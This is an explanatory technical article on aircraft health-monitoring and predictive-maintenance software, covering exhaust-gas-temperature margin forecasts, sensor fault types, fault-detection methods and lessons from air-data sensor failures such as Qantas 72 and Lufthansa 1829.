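# How aviation maintenance AI should handle missing sensor data and unusual conditions

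## What maintenance AI does and what dangerous advice means

Aircraft health monitoring uses data from an aircraft's own sensors to judge the condition of its engines and systems. Airlines and manufacturers use it to find developing faults early, so that they can plan a repair instead of cancelling a flight. When the analysis also forecasts how long a part will last, the industry calls it predictive maintenance. To analyze the data with machine learning, engineers train a model on past flights, and the model then estimates what a healthy engine would read or picks out patterns that tend to come before a failure. Some software still uses physics-based models instead. In Aviation Week's *Speeding Up Data Transfer for Predictive Maintenance*, the engine maker Pratt & Whitney describes its predictive algorithms as traditionally physics-based, with machine-learning versions in development.

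Most of these systems exist to save money. Rajamani, in *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation*, notes that most have no effect on safety, so airlines could adopt them without much regard to regulation. Meissner, Pohya and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory pathways to certifiable condition based maintenance solutions in aviation*, likewise found that current use is limited to non-critical tasks and avoiding unplanned repairs. But airlines would also like to drop scheduled inspections that rarely find anything, and a few have a way to do so. Boeing now advertises a service that replaces fixed inspection intervals on "select fleets" with inspections based on the aircraft's actual condition. Once an airline relies on a system to decide when to inspect, the system's robustness matters, meaning whether it still behaves acceptably when its inputs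 are faulty, missing or unusual.

### From the sensor to the signature

Exhaust gas temperature (EGT) is a good reading to follow because a worn engine needs more fuel to produce the same thrust, so its exhaust runs hotter. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Exhaust Gas Temperature of Turbofan Engines* (2022), Kefalas, de Santiago Rojo and colleagues at Leiden University and the airline KLM call EGT the standard industrial indicator of an engine's health.

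Onboard, the reading takes two routes. A monitoring computer picks out one value at take-off and another in cruise, and packs each into a short report, called a snapshot, with several hundred other parameters. *Rare Failure Prediction via Event Matching for Aerospace Applications* (2019), which draws on telemetry from 32 aircraft, uses engine reports with between 318 and 406 parameters each. The aircraft sends the snapshot in flight over ACARS, a radio or satellite message link. According to the trade magazine Aircraft Commerce, that link carries no more than 1 to 2 megabytes a day. A snapshot takes up about 10 kilobytes, according to AVM Magazine, whereas the newest GE engines each produce around 25 megabytes per flight hour. At that rate, one hour of data from one engine would take more than ten days to send over ACARS.

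So the aircraft transfers the complete record after landing, from a recorder that logs the whole flight. KLM's recordings from a Boeing 787 engine contain 696 parameters. *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management*, by three Boeing engineers, Sindewald, Latini and Rice, describes two more sources, a newer onboard function on the 737 MAX and the very detailed recordings from flight tests.

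| Data source | Sampling | When the ground has it | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snapshot report | One value each at take-off and in cruise; other phases on some aircraft types | During the flight, in near-real time | Kefalas and colleagues; Aviation Week |
| Full-flight recording | Typically once per second | After landing: typically 1–2 days with processing, but within minutes of engine shutdown on Pratt & Whitney's system | Sindewald and colleagues; Aviation Week |
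| 737 MAX onboard health function | Selected data at high resolution | Fast enough for real-time alerts | Sindewald and colleagues |
| Flight-test recording | Up to 100 times per second | Serves the development of alerts, not daily monitoring | Sindewald and colleagues |

Two snapshots per flight are enough to track wear that builds up over hundreds of flights, but they can easily miss brief events, such as a valve that sticks for forty seconds during the climb. Derber, in *MRO Memo*, quotes an Airbus spokesperson as saying that snapshot reports "have not been designed for predictive purposes". The full recordings also have gaps. In 2020 *Aircraft Commerce* reported that airlines mostly downloaded engine data by hand and on a sample basis, and that the recorder overwrote much of it between downloads. Data can therefore be missing from the ground record even when every sensor worked.

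On the ground, software turns the temperature into a measure of wear. The raw value is of little use alone, because it depends on the weather and on how hard the engine was working. Airbus' *Prevention of EGT Overlimit Events* gives the effect of outside air as roughly 3 °C of EGT for every 1 °C, at the same take-off thrust. The software therefore compares the measured value with the value that a performance model predicts for the same conditions, and the difference is the residual. It then carries the residual over to worst-case take-off conditions and compares the result with the permitted limit, called the redline. In simplified form:

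> residual = measured EGT − predicted EGT
>
> projected EGT = predicted EGT in the worst conditions + residual
>
> EGT margin = redline − projected EGT

The exhaust gas temperature (EGT) margin shrinks as the engine wears. Taking off at reduced thrust limits this wear, but Airbus warns that it also makes the margin calculation less accurate, so an airline has to plan an occasional full-thrust take-off to get a reliable figure.

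When the margin or another indicator crosses a preset level, the system raises an alert. Airlines may choose an earlier level than the manufacturer's. In *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, gives the example of an airline that removes a brake at 5 percent wear remaining, although the manufacturer's alert level is 2 percent. *Every Flight Counts* (Levingston, 2020) describes how GE analysts in Cincinnati and Shanghai study the data around the clock and send recommendations to the airline. GE and its partner Safran monitor about 38,000 engines.

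In the last step, the airline turns the recommendation into a task, a technician inspects the engine, and a qualified engineer signs for the work. Under the FAA guidance, anyone who uses monitoring data to determine that an aircraft is airworthy must hold a mechanic's or repairman's certificate. Monitoring cannot replace the inspections required after certain safety-critical work. If data is missing, the airline may have to return to the manual task.

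Maintenance AI runs on the ground and advises staff. It does not steer, brake or release an aircraft to service. The engine's own electronic control, not the maintenance tool, manages thrust, and a separate cockpit alert warns the pilots when EGT passes its limit. Some systems, including flight controls, do need built-in health monitoring to work, but that monitoring runs onboard. Because staff keep full authority over the decision, advisory tools like these fall in the lowest AI level defined by EASA, the European regulator.

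### Anomaly, diagnosis and remaining life

A maintenance model can produce an anomaly alert, a diagnosis or an estimate of remaining useful life, and these have very different data requirements.

An anomaly alert means only that a reading has left its expected range. In a 2020 case that Levingston recounts, GE's Shanghai team noticed unusually high temperatures in a nacelle, the housing around an engine, and asked the airline to check. The team did not know the cause, and the mechanics did not find it at first. The readings stayed abnormal until the mechanics found a leaking pipe and replaced a pressure line.

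A diagnosis identifies the fault. In that case, it would have identified the leaking line, and the mechanics would not have had to search for it. But a model can identify only faults for which engineers have given it examples or rules, and examples are scarce. In the telemetry used in *Rare Failure Prediction via Event Matching for Aerospace Applications*, most flights produced no warnings of any kind.

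Remaining useful life is the predicted number of flights or hours before a part needs repair or replacement. The prediction depends on the part's present condition and on the assumption that the airline will keep using the aircraft much as before. An engine that moves from a cool coastal network to a hot, dusty one can wear faster than predicted from its history.

Staff can make errors when they mistake one type of output for another. Meissner and colleagues distinguish an alert, which calls for further investigation, from an alarm, which calls for a repair. A mechanic who replaces a part based only on an anomaly alert is guessing at the diagnosis. The confusion also distorts evaluation. Sindewald and colleagues point out that a very successful diagnostic alert can look poor under metrics designed for predictive alerts.

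### Edge cases, dropouts and the two kinds of error

An edge case is a rare situation at or near the limits of what the system was designed for. The LEAP-1A, an engine on the Airbus A320neo, had one in its first years of service. Aircraft Commerce (2022) reports that ceramic material around the high-pressure turbine blades broke away in some engines after only 300 to 2,800 flights, and that the EGT margin then fell suddenly by 30 °C or more. A model trained only on slow, steady wear would have had no example of such a drop.

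A sensor dropout is a period in which a sensor or its data link delivers no reading. Sensors can also deliver wrong readings, for instance by drifting or sticking. Airbus describes an A321 that took off at full thrust on a 30 °C day with its air conditioning on. At 90 feet, both engines exceeded their exhaust gas temperature (EGT) limit and both compressors stalled. The crew shut one engine down, restarted it during the return and landed without further trouble. The manufacturer found both engines dirty, eroded and worn. The investigation also noted that an interruption in sending engine data to the manufacturer had not helped in assessing the wear in time. Airbus does not blame the event on the lost data, and it would be hard to show that an alert would have prevented it, but the people monitoring the engines had an incomplete record while the engines deteriorated.

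A missed fault is a fault for which the system gives no alert, and a false alarm is an alert when there is no fault. For example, a valve on the 737 MAX regulates the air that cools the hot air the engine supplies to other systems. The seal in the valve's actuator can tear, and Boeing built an alert to catch the tear early. If the seal tears and a maintenance light comes on with no earlier alert, the system has missed the fault. If an alert leads the airline to remove a valve that has nothing wrong with it, the alert was a false alarm.

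In practice, the "false alarm" label is less reliable than it looks. The FAA asks certain operators to report both the faults that a system failed to detect and the detected faults that workshop tests did not confirm. But an unconfirmed detection is weaker evidence of a system error than a confirmed miss. The mechanics who first looked at GE's overheated nacelle found nothing, and if an airline had closed the case then, it would have recorded a real leak as a false alarm.

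### The four forms of dangerous advice

Advice from a maintenance system is dangerous when it leads staff to leave a fault in place or create one. The system can do this by falsely reassuring staff, recommending the wrong repair or an unsafe extension of an inspection interval, or issuing alerts so unreliable that staff ignore them.

The central danger is false reassurance, when a system that cannot detect a fault reports a healthy aircraft. For example, an engine's data may stop arriving while the screen still shows the last margin it received, in green. No alert appears because there is no new data to compare with the threshold. An engineer may then read "no alert" as "checked and normal" when the engine has not been checked. Since nothing prompts anyone to look, the error can last as long as the gap in the data. Under the FAA guidance, an airline should explain how it notifies its staff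 when part of the chain from aircraft to analysis is missing, as well as when a reading exceeds its threshold.

With approval, an airline can use monitoring data to lengthen the interval between inspections, but the FAA allows this only for systems it has certified for the purpose. A maintenance programme applies to a whole fleet, so an unsafe extension affects every aircraft in it. The FAA therefore wants airlines to have a procedure for gaps in the fleet-wide data behind such changes. An extension is also hard to prove safe in advance because, as Meissner and colleagues observe, developers need to justify a longer interval without waiting that long.

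A mistaken diagnosis leads to the wrong repair. A technician replaces a healthy part, the faulty one stays on the aircraft, and the maintenance record shows the problem as solved. Because of that record, the next person who sees a slightly odd reading has a reason to discount it.

Unreliable alerts become harmful when staff have learned to dismiss them and a true one arrives. Sindewald and colleagues warn that a failure to retire old alerts can lead to "operator fatigue and distrust". Their example is the 737 MAX valve. After the supplier redesigned it, failures fell sharply and the old alerts became obsolete on every modified aircraft, so Boeing is suppressing them for airlines that have reported the change. Replacing the old valves has taken years, and during that time the same alert has been valid on some aircraft and obsolete on others.

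### Why the errors are not equal

An unneeded inspection takes labour and keeps the aircraft on the ground for some time. The industry already accepts many such inspections, since most scheduled preventive tasks lead to no restorative work, according to Meissner and colleagues. A missed fault can do far more harm. In 2010 the FAA ordered airlines to keep monitoring the loss of EGT margin on certain CFM56-5B engines and lowered the deterioration threshold from 80 °C to 75 °C. The aim was to prevent compressor stalls that "could prevent continued safe flight or landing", a more serious risk than most monitoring addresses.

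Simple arithmetic shows how far the imbalance goes. Let *c* be the cost of an inspection, *L* the cost of a missed fault and *p* the probability that the fault is present, and assume that the inspection always finds it. Inspecting is then cheaper on average whenever

> *p* × *L* > *c*, or *p* > *c* / *L*.

If a missed fault costs a thousand times as much as an inspection (an illustrative ratio), the inspection is worthwhile whenever the probability of a fault is above 0.1 percent. Hundreds of such inspections could find nothing, and each would still have been the right decision. But this calculation treats every inspection as independent, and a team that has found nothing three hundred times may look less carefully the next time.

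Repairs have to be weighed differently because an unneeded repair carries some risk. Meissner and colleagues note that technicians who open panels, disconnect lines and fit new parts can leave panels unsecured, install wrong or worn parts, over-tighten bolts, introduce contamination or leave tools behind. They cite research that linked roughly 7 percent of the commercial aviation incidents in FAA records from 1999 to 2008 to maintenance, and faulty installation is the most frequent type of maintenance error. These figures don't isolate unneeded repairs, and the risk per job is probably small. It is still a good reason to inspect first when an alert is doubtful, and to replace parts only if the inspection shows a need.

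### An illustrative engine

The engine in this example is illustrative, with round numbers that make the arithmetic easy. It has 18 °C of EGT margin left and loses 0.03 °C per flight. If the wear continues at the same rate,

> 18 °C ÷ 0.03 °C per flight = 600 flights

remain before the margin is gone. That is its remaining useful life as far as EGT is concerned; some other part may reach its own limit sooner.

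This engine is wearing fast. It loses 0.03 °C per flight, or 30 °C per 1,000 flights. Aircraft Commerce gives about 15 °C for a LEAP-1A's first 1,000 flights and about 5 °C per 1,000 after that, and 3 °C per 1,000 for a CFM56-5B once its rate has settled. At the later LEAP-1A rate, the same 18 °C would last 3,600 flights instead of 600. LEAP-1A engines typically make 1,900 to 2,000 flights a year, so 600 flights take less than four months, which leaves an airline little time to notice a mistake.

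The 600 flights are a planning figure for when the engine should go to the workshop, not the point at which it fails. Airbus explains that the redline is not a hard limit, because an undamaged engine can run above it without losing thrust, although it wears faster. An engine with a slightly positive margin may also exceed the redline on a demanding take-off, while one with a slightly negative margin may stay below it. Aviation Week's *Engine MROs Seek Improved EGT Margins* reports a claim by StandardAero, a repair company, that a workshop visit can restore the margin to 70–80 percent of its level in a new engine.

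Small errors in the data change the forecast considerably. Each 1 °C of error in the margin changes it by about 33 flights. An error in the outside air temperature has a larger effect. If that sensor reads 1 °C too high, the performance model predicts an EGT about 3 °C too high, the residual comes out 3 °C too low, and the margin appears to be 21 °C. The forecast then rises to 700 flights, which is 100 too many. A sudden LEAP-type loss of 30 °C or more would use up the whole margin at once, whichever of the 600 flights it happened on.

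## How sensors fail and how a bad reading is detected

An outside-air sensor that reads 1 °C too high adds 100 flights to the forecast for the illustrative engine. The reading alone doesn't reveal the error, because a slightly warmer day would produce the same number. Other faults are obvious, such as an exhaust temperature of zero on a running engine. How quickly software can find a fault depends largely on how the fault appears in the data, so it helps to sort sensor faults by how they appear as well as by what broke.

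### What each fault looks like

| Fault | Trace in the data | Possible cause | What can hide it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dropout | No value, or a "no data" marker | Broken wire, lost transmission | Software that repeats the last value |
| Frozen value | The same number again and again | Iced-up vane, blocked port | Steady flight, when the true value barely changes |
| Constant offset | The right shape at the wrong level | Poor calibration | An offset older than the record, so that no step appears |
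| Slow drift | An error that grows over many flights | Ageing of the sensor | Real wear, which grows at a similar pace |
| Spike | A few wildly wrong values, then normal ones | Interference, mislabelled data | Sampling too slow to record it |
| Noise | Wide scatter around a correct average | Loose connector | Averaging |
| Wrong time stamp | Correct values at the wrong moment | Clocks that disagree | Steady flight |
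| Corruption inside a computer | Any of the above, often in several quantities at once | Hardware or software fault | A message that still has a valid format |

A dropout is the easiest to detect, provided that the software records it as a gap. If the software repeats the last value instead, the dropout becomes a frozen value. (Filling the gap with an estimate raises problems of its own.)

A blockage in an airliner's airspeed sensors can produce different errors depending on which opening is blocked and whether the aircraft is climbing or descending. The aircraft calculates its airspeed from two pressures. A forward-facing pitot tube measures the total pressure of the oncoming air, and a static port on the side of the fuselage measures the pressure of the surrounding air. *Fault Detection and Estimation of Fault Redundant Airspeed using Unscented Kalman Filter*, by Janakiraman, Schopferer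 and de Visser, describes the effects of blockages. With a blocked pitot tube, the indicated speed rises as the aircraft climbs and falls as it descends. A blocked static port has the opposite effect, and if everything is blocked, the indicated speed freezes. In level flight at a steady speed, the readings can look normal with any of these faults. Blockages are also a maintenance matter because insects and dirt get into uncovered tubes on parked aircraft. The paper cites an Airbus count in which obstructed pitot tubes caused 44 of 55 reported cases of unreliable airspeed at take-off.

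Wrong time stamps do most harm when conditions change quickly. If EGT is rising by 10 °C per second and its time stamps are half a second out of step with the thrust data, the comparison with the model is wrong by 5 °C, even though both sensors work perfectly. In steady cruise, the same offset causes no error. *A Review of Fault Diagnosis Techniques Applied to Aircraft Air Data Sensors* (Lima Lopes, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues at Airbus and the French laboratory LAAS, 2024) surveys more than 40 papers. It discusses a method that estimates the time offset between air data and inertial measurements, and notes that this offset is observable only during manoeuvres.

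### Checks on a single signal

The simplest checks need one sensor and a few fixed limits:

> range: lowest plausible value ≤ *y* ≤ highest plausible value
>
> rate of change: |*y*<sub>now</sub> − *y*<sub>before</sub>| ÷ elapsed time ≤ highest plausible rate
>
> staleness: time since the last new message, and time since the value last changed, ≤ set limits

A range check must accept every value a healthy aircraft can produce, from a cold morning to a hot, heavy take-off, so its limits are wide. An EGT sensor that reads 40 °C too low will usually pass. Narrower limits would catch this error but would also reject correct readings on unusual days.

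Rate checks catch spikes and sudden steps but miss slow drift. In maintenance, they also risk hiding real damage. Damage to some LEAP-1A turbines, for example, showed up as a sudden step, and software that treats every large jump between flights as a sensor error would discard that evidence.

Detecting stale data takes two tests, one for whether new messages are arriving and one for whether the value in them is changing, because a data link can keep delivering new messages that contain an old value. A short time limit on unchanged values produces false alarms in smooth cruise, when healthy readings hardly move, and a long one delays detection. Software that receives only two snapshots per flight cannot detect a value freezing during the flight, only that the value has stayed the same from one flight to the next.

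Aircraft already use limit checks widely. Lima Lopes and colleagues consider them simple and reliable but advise against relying on them alone because they often lack sensitivity. An offset or slow drift, for example, can stay within all the limits for months.

### Qantas 72: spikes that passed the checks

The best evidence on how these checks fail comes from flight controls, because investigators examine flight control failures in great detail. The airliner cases below all involved systems that used fixed rules rather than machine learning, but a maintenance model can receive readings with the same faults from the same sensors and computers.

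On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet suddenly pitched nose-down, injuring at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report on the accident, traces the event to false readings of angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls.

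The A330 had three air data units, each of which supplied its own angle. The flight control computers compared the three values 25 times a second and normally flew the aircraft on the average of the first two. Their protection against a bad value worked as follows:

1. If sensor 1 or 2 differed from the median, the middle of the three values, by more than a threshold, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
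2. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
3. Otherwise, after 1.2 seconds, they went back to the current average. They accepted the first new sample without comparing it with the median and without limiting its rate of change.

Air data unit 1 sent a spike that lasted less than a second, so the computers did not reject the unit. A second spike was present when the 1.2-second period ended. According to the manufacturer's simulation, sensor 1 then read 50.6° and sensor 2 read 2.3°, an average of about 26°. The computers responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall and moved the elevators 10° to push the nose down.

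The computers also had a range check that would have turned off the stall protection if the angle of attack had gone outside −10° to +30°. They applied these limits to the averaged value, so the check missed the false reading of 50.6° because the average was only 26°. Checking each sensor before averaging would have caught this spike, but not the false values of 16.9° that the recorder captured later in the flight.

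The ATSB concluded that the air data unit's processor had probably attached the value of one quantity to the label of another. The vane on the fuselage was not at fault, although the corrupted data looked like a spike from outside the unit. The unit sent the false air data as valid, and none of its built-in tests could detect the problem. Investigators never determined the trigger. They knew of only three such failures in 128 million hours of operation, and one of the other two had involved the same unit on the same aircraft in 2006. The unit worked normally after being switched off and on.

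That last detail is a problem for maintenance because a unit with this fault can pass a ground test. The flight data may not show the fault either. The second spike lasted between 0.4 seconds and one second, and a recording sampled once per second has only a 40 percent chance of catching a 0.4-second spike.

### Voting between duplicate sensors

If an aircraft has several sensors for the same quantity, software can compare them. With two sensors, it can detect a disagreement but cannot identify which one is wrong. With three, the software can take the median and reject any sensor that stays too far from it for too long.

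The threshold has to allow for differences between working sensors. On the A330, sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage and the other two are close together on the right, so in a sideslip the right-hand pair can differ from sensor 1 without a fault. The ATSB explains that this is why Airbus used an average of sensors 1 and 2 instead of the median. The median could have followed the two right-hand sensors even when sensor 1 was closest to the true value. Loosening the threshold to avoid rejecting good sensors in such conditions also lets small offsets through.

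Voting rests on an assumption that CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* of ADDSAFE, a European research project with Airbus on fault diagnosis, states clearly: most of the sensors are healthy and accurate, so the one that differs must be faulty. Take three angle-of-attack sensors that read 2.0°, 2.1° and 7.9°. The first two froze some minutes ago, and the true angle has since risen to 7.9°. With an illustrative threshold of 3°,

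> median = 2.1°
>
> differences from the median = 0.1°, 0.0° and 5.8°

and the software rejects the only correct sensor. Using the mean does not help. The mean is 4.0°, the differences are 2.0°, 1.9° and 3.9°, and the third sensor still loses. After that, the remaining two agree to within 0.1° and pass every further comparison. Data from this aircraft would look unusually clean.

### Lufthansa 1829: two frozen sensors

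The *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, the German accident investigation agency, describes a sensor failure on a Lufthansa A321 with 109 people on board on 5 November 2014. Two of the three angle-of-attack sensors froze about eight minutes after take-off from Bilbao, at an outside temperature of −35 °C, and stayed at about 4.5° for the next hour and a half. As the aircraft accelerated, the angle at which its stall protection steps in fell, by design, until it reached 4.2°, which was below the frozen reading. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the system pushed the nose down and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The captain stopped the descent by pulling the sidestick fully back, and the crew then had to hold it well back for most of an hour to stay level.

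The flight control computers rejected the healthy sensor, sensor 3, about a minute after the dive began. Their vote therefore didn't cause the dive, but it discarded the only correct reading and misled people on the ground. The aircraft had automatically sent all three angles to the airline's technicians at 08:11. Its fault display showed a message about sensor 3, and the technicians first suggested switching off the unit connected to it. The crew did so, nothing changed, and they switched it back on. The technicians reached the right diagnosis at 08:52, 41 minutes after the aircraft sent the data, when they wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. A few minutes later the crew switched off unit 2 and regained normal handling.

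A staleness check could have helped, because both readings had been constant for more than six minutes before the dive and a five-minute limit would have flagged the two sensors in time. That limit might also flag healthy sensors in smooth air, though it is hard to say how often. Several airlines had searched their flight data for sensors with suspiciously constant values, but the BFU notes that their algorithms differed. The software needs to test for frozen values before it votes so that it can exclude the frozen pair. Otherwise, the vote will already have excluded the good sensor.

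### When sensors fail together

Airbus had considered the possibility of two sensors going wrong together when it designed the A330. According to the ATSB, the company judged it "extremely improbable", which in certification means less than once in a billion flight hours. That is easy to believe if sensors fail independently. Suppose that each fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance that some two of the three fail in the same hour is then about

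> 3 × (10<sup>−5</sup>)<sup>2</sup> = 3 × 10<sup>−10</sup>.

But a single cause that disables two sensors once in ten million hours (10<sup>−7</sup> per hour) is about 300 times more likely than that. In a vote among three sensors, the risk of such a common-mode fault can matter far more than each sensor's reliability.

Lima Lopes and colleagues list several such causes, including icing, lightning, damage to the aircraft's nose and maintenance errors, such as the classic one of leaving covers on pitot tubes. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that water entered the bodies of an A320's angle-of-attack sensors when the aircraft was rinsed three days before its 2008 accident near Perpignan. The water froze at about 32,000 feet, and two of the vanes stopped moving. Noom, de Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneously Identifying the System Dynamics and Fault Isolation*, cite a count of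 more than 35 recorded incidents between 2003 and 2010 in which commercial aircraft had several faulty air data sensors at once. Not all of these would have defeated a vote, because faulty sensors do that only if they agree with each other.

After the Lufthansa incident, Airbus and EASA introduced an emergency procedure for crews. The FAA later cited a report that certain angle-of-attack sensors seemed more susceptible to adverse environmental conditions, and issued a final rule requiring airlines to replace them. Replacing the sensors addresses the common cause, which no change to the voting threshold could do.

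### One sensor, and data corrupted after the sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its MCAS software, which could push the nose down, used only one of them at a time. *Air Data Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Lu, van Kampen and colleagues, 2021) cites it as a case in which sensor faults wrongly triggered an onboard system and led to fatal accidents. Two aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and in Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. Indonesian investigators found that the sensor in the first crash, a recently fitted replacement, read about 21° too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. A constant offset of that size passes a staleness check and may well pass a range check. Comparing the two sensors would have exposed the error immediately, though not which sensor was wrong. Boeing's redesigned software makes that comparison and keeps MCAS off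 when the sensors disagree.

Comparing sensors does not catch data that is corrupted later. In October 2025 an A320 briefly pitched down without a command from its crew. EASA reported a limited loss of altitude and named a malfunction of a flight control computer as a possible contributing factor. Airbus said its analysis showed that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and airlines had to modify or replace the affected computers. The ATSB had considered a similar explanation for Qantas 72, that a high-energy particle struck a chip. It found too little evidence to decide, but identified such strikes as a continuing risk for airborne equipment.

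The usual defence against faults is to do the calculation twice. Each flight control computer on the A330 has two separate channels that compute the same result, and the computer stops performing a function if their results differ by more than a threshold for a set time. This catches a fault in one channel but not a wrong value that reaches both, such as a false angle of attack from an air data unit.

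### Residuals from a physical model

A way around the voting problem is to calculate what a sensor ought to read from different kinds of measurement. The test then uses the residual, as engine monitoring does:

> *r* = *y* − *ŷ*,

where *y* is the measured and *ŷ* the expected value. In still air with the wings level, for example, the angle of attack is roughly the aircraft's pitch angle minus its climb angle, and the aircraft can work out both without the vanes. Suppose that the pitch is 10.4° and the climb angle 2.5°. The expected angle of attack is 7.9°, and the residuals of the three sensors in the voting example are −5.9°, −5.8° and 0.0°. The sensor that lost the vote turns out to be the good one.

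Wind is the main difficulty with this calculation. At an airspeed of 100 metres per second, an upward gust of 5 metres per second changes the true angle of attack by about 3°, so the residual jumps even though no sensor is faulty. Setting the threshold above the effect of gusts avoids these false alarms, but the check then misses any smaller sensor offset.

Many methods use a Kalman filter, which repeats a prediction and a correction at every time step. It predicts the next reading from the laws of motion, calculates the residual, and then moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement:

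> new estimate = *ŷ* + *K* × *r*,

where the gain *K* is larger when the measurements are more trustworthy than the model. The filter also keeps track of how large a residual to expect, so the test can be whether *r* exceeds, say, three times its usual scatter.

The correction step makes slow sensor drift hard to detect, because the estimate follows the drifting readings. If a sensor drifts by an amount *d* at each step while the true quantity stays constant, the residual in a simple filter with a constant gain *K* settles at *d* ÷ *K*. For a drift of 0.03 °C per flight and a gain of 0.1, the residual is 0.3 °C, which is far too small to notice. Real wear at 0.03 °C per flight would be just as hard to detect. Software that follows wear therefore has to compare the engine with a fixed baseline, not an estimate that keeps adapting.

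Averaging residuals over several flights makes a comparison with a fixed baseline more sensitive. Suppose the EGT residual of a healthy engine varies between flights with a standard deviation of 4 °C. An alarm set at 12 °C will rarely sound by mistake, but it will also rarely catch a sensor offset of 3 °C. If the errors are independent, the average of 16 flights has a standard deviation of only 1 °C, so a 3 °C offset stands out. A busy short-haul aircraft makes 16 flights in about three days. That delay is harmless for slow wear but may be too long if a turbine is shedding material.

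### What a test on real flight data found

Lu and colleagues tried to separate sensor faults from turbulence by running two Kalman filters side by side. One filter uses a model with no fault, and the other includes the size of a possible fault as an extra unknown. At each step, the method compares how well the two models fit recent readings and declares a fault when the second becomes more probable. The researchers then added a step that estimates the strength of the turbulence from recent residuals, so that the filters allow for larger errors in rough air.

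The researchers tested the method on recordings from a Cessna Citation II, a business jet that Delft University of Technology uses for research. The aircraft entered turbulence about 20 seconds into the record. Real faults in flight would have been dangerous, so the researchers added artificial offsets to the recorded air data. Without the adaptation step, the method gave many false alarms once the turbulence began. With it, the method detected every fault, including simultaneous ones, and gave no false alarms. It also gave no false alarms in four simulated levels of turbulence, the worst of them close to a thunderstorm.

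This is a good result, though the method handles only offsets. Janakiraman and colleagues extended the idea to frozen readings and steadily growing errors, but tested it only on a simulator.

Another Delft group got a less favourable result in 2024. Noom and colleagues ran the published code on about 50 seconds of Citation data in which they had altered the airspeed and the angle of attack. The code detected a fault but could not accurately determine the size of the error or which measurement was faulty. Their own method found when both faults began and their shape, but it did not estimate their size accurately either. It used the two air data signals and the elevator position, and fitted 80 possible fault patterns, with 40 starting times for each measurement.

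The comparison was not quite fair, because the group used the older code with its default settings and was testing a competing method. But an airline that installs such software without tuning it might get a similar result. The short record is a larger limitation. A detector that gives a false alarm every two minutes on average would still give none in 50 seconds about two times in three. A result this short is therefore very little evidence of how often false alarms would occur in a fleet that flies thousands of hours a week.

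### Learned detectors

Machine learning can replace the physical model. The simplest version trains a neural network on fault-free flights to estimate one sensor's reading from the others, then tests the residual as before. Lima Lopes and colleagues describe one such estimator whose developers say it detects airspeed errors as small as 0.7 metres per second without frequent false alarms. This estimator is adaptive, meaning it pulls its estimate towards the measured value, so it should be prone to missing slow drift, as the Kalman filter is.

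An autoencoder checks all the readings together. It is a neural network that compresses a set of readings, such as exhaust temperature, fuel flow and shaft speeds, into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the originals. Engineers train it on healthy data only, so it learns how the readings normally go together. A faulty sensor breaks that pattern, and the reconstruction gets worse:

> error = sum of (reading − reconstructed reading)<sup>2</sup> over all sensors.

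The software raises an alert when the error exceeds a threshold, which engineers often set from the errors on healthy flights. If 99.9 percent of healthy samples fall below the threshold, a healthy two-hour flight sampled once per second will still produce about seven false alarms, because it has 7,200 samples. Requiring ten high errors in a row removes most of these false alarms, but the software then misses any spike shorter than ten samples.

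The main attraction of an autoencoder is that it does not need examples of faults. Classifiers, the usual alternative, learn from labelled faults and can identify the type of fault. Lima Lopes and colleagues doubt that labelled faults will ever be representative enough, because air data sensors fail in ways that nobody predicted. They recommend methods that learn from healthy data, but found that researchers working on air data sensors had largely ignored these methods.

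These methods can also miss faults and raise false alarms. If a sensor already had an offset during the training flights, the network learns the offset as normal. If engineers regularly retrain it on recent data, it can learn a slow drift as normal too. An autoencoder can reconstruct a faulty set of readings quite well if the errors happen to fit the usual pattern. It may also give a high reconstruction error for a healthy aircraft in conditions that were missing from its training data (out-of-distribution inputs), so a high error alone does not prove a sensor fault.

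The published accuracy figures are also weaker evidence than they appear. Most of the learned detectors in the review had been tested on simulated data, which often differs considerably from data recorded in real operation. In one study the training and test samples came from the same flights, so the network may have scored well by recognizing those flights. Data from airline service is the most realistic, but it is sampled at low rates, has gaps, and often lacks some of the quantities a detector needs.

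### Sensor fault or component fault?

All of these methods detect a disagreement, but none shows directly whether the sensor is wrong or the aircraft has changed. This distinction is crucial for a maintenance system because dismissing a real fault as a bad reading creates the false reassurance that the system should prevent.

One test case in the ADDSAFE project was an aileron, a control surface on the wing, that sits at a slightly wrong angle in cruise. Other surfaces compensate, and the aircraft burns more fuel. CORDIS lists three possible causes: an offset in the position sensor, a jammed surface, or a broken connection between the surface and the rod that moves it. These can look much alike in steady flight, but they differ when the pilot or autopilot commands a movement. With a sensor offset, the surface moves and the reading changes with it. With a jam, nothing moves. With a broken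 connection, the rod and its sensor respond normally but the aircraft does not. Software that can't identify the cause from hours of cruise data may therefore be able to do so by waiting for a manoeuvre.

In an engine, the equivalent is a second measurement that the real fault would also affect. Let *w* be the rise in exhaust temperature due to wear and *b* the error of the temperature sensor. The EGT residual is

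> *r* = *w* + *b*.

If *r* is 6 °C, the engine may be running 6 °C hotter, the sensor may be reading 6 °C too high, or a combination of engine change and sensor error may add up to 6 °C. Averaging more flights cannot separate the two, because there is only one equation for two unknowns. Fuel flow can help, because wear raises it too. If fuel flow has risen by the expected amount, wear is the likely explanation. If it has not changed, the most likely cause is an error in the temperature sensor.

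If the residuals of both engines on an aircraft shift by the same amount on the same day, the cause is more likely a shared input, such as the outside air temperature, than identical wear in both engines. Mechanics can also swap interchangeable sensors between the engines. If the odd reading moves with the sensor, the sensor is faulty. If it stays with the engine, the problem is in the engine or its wiring.

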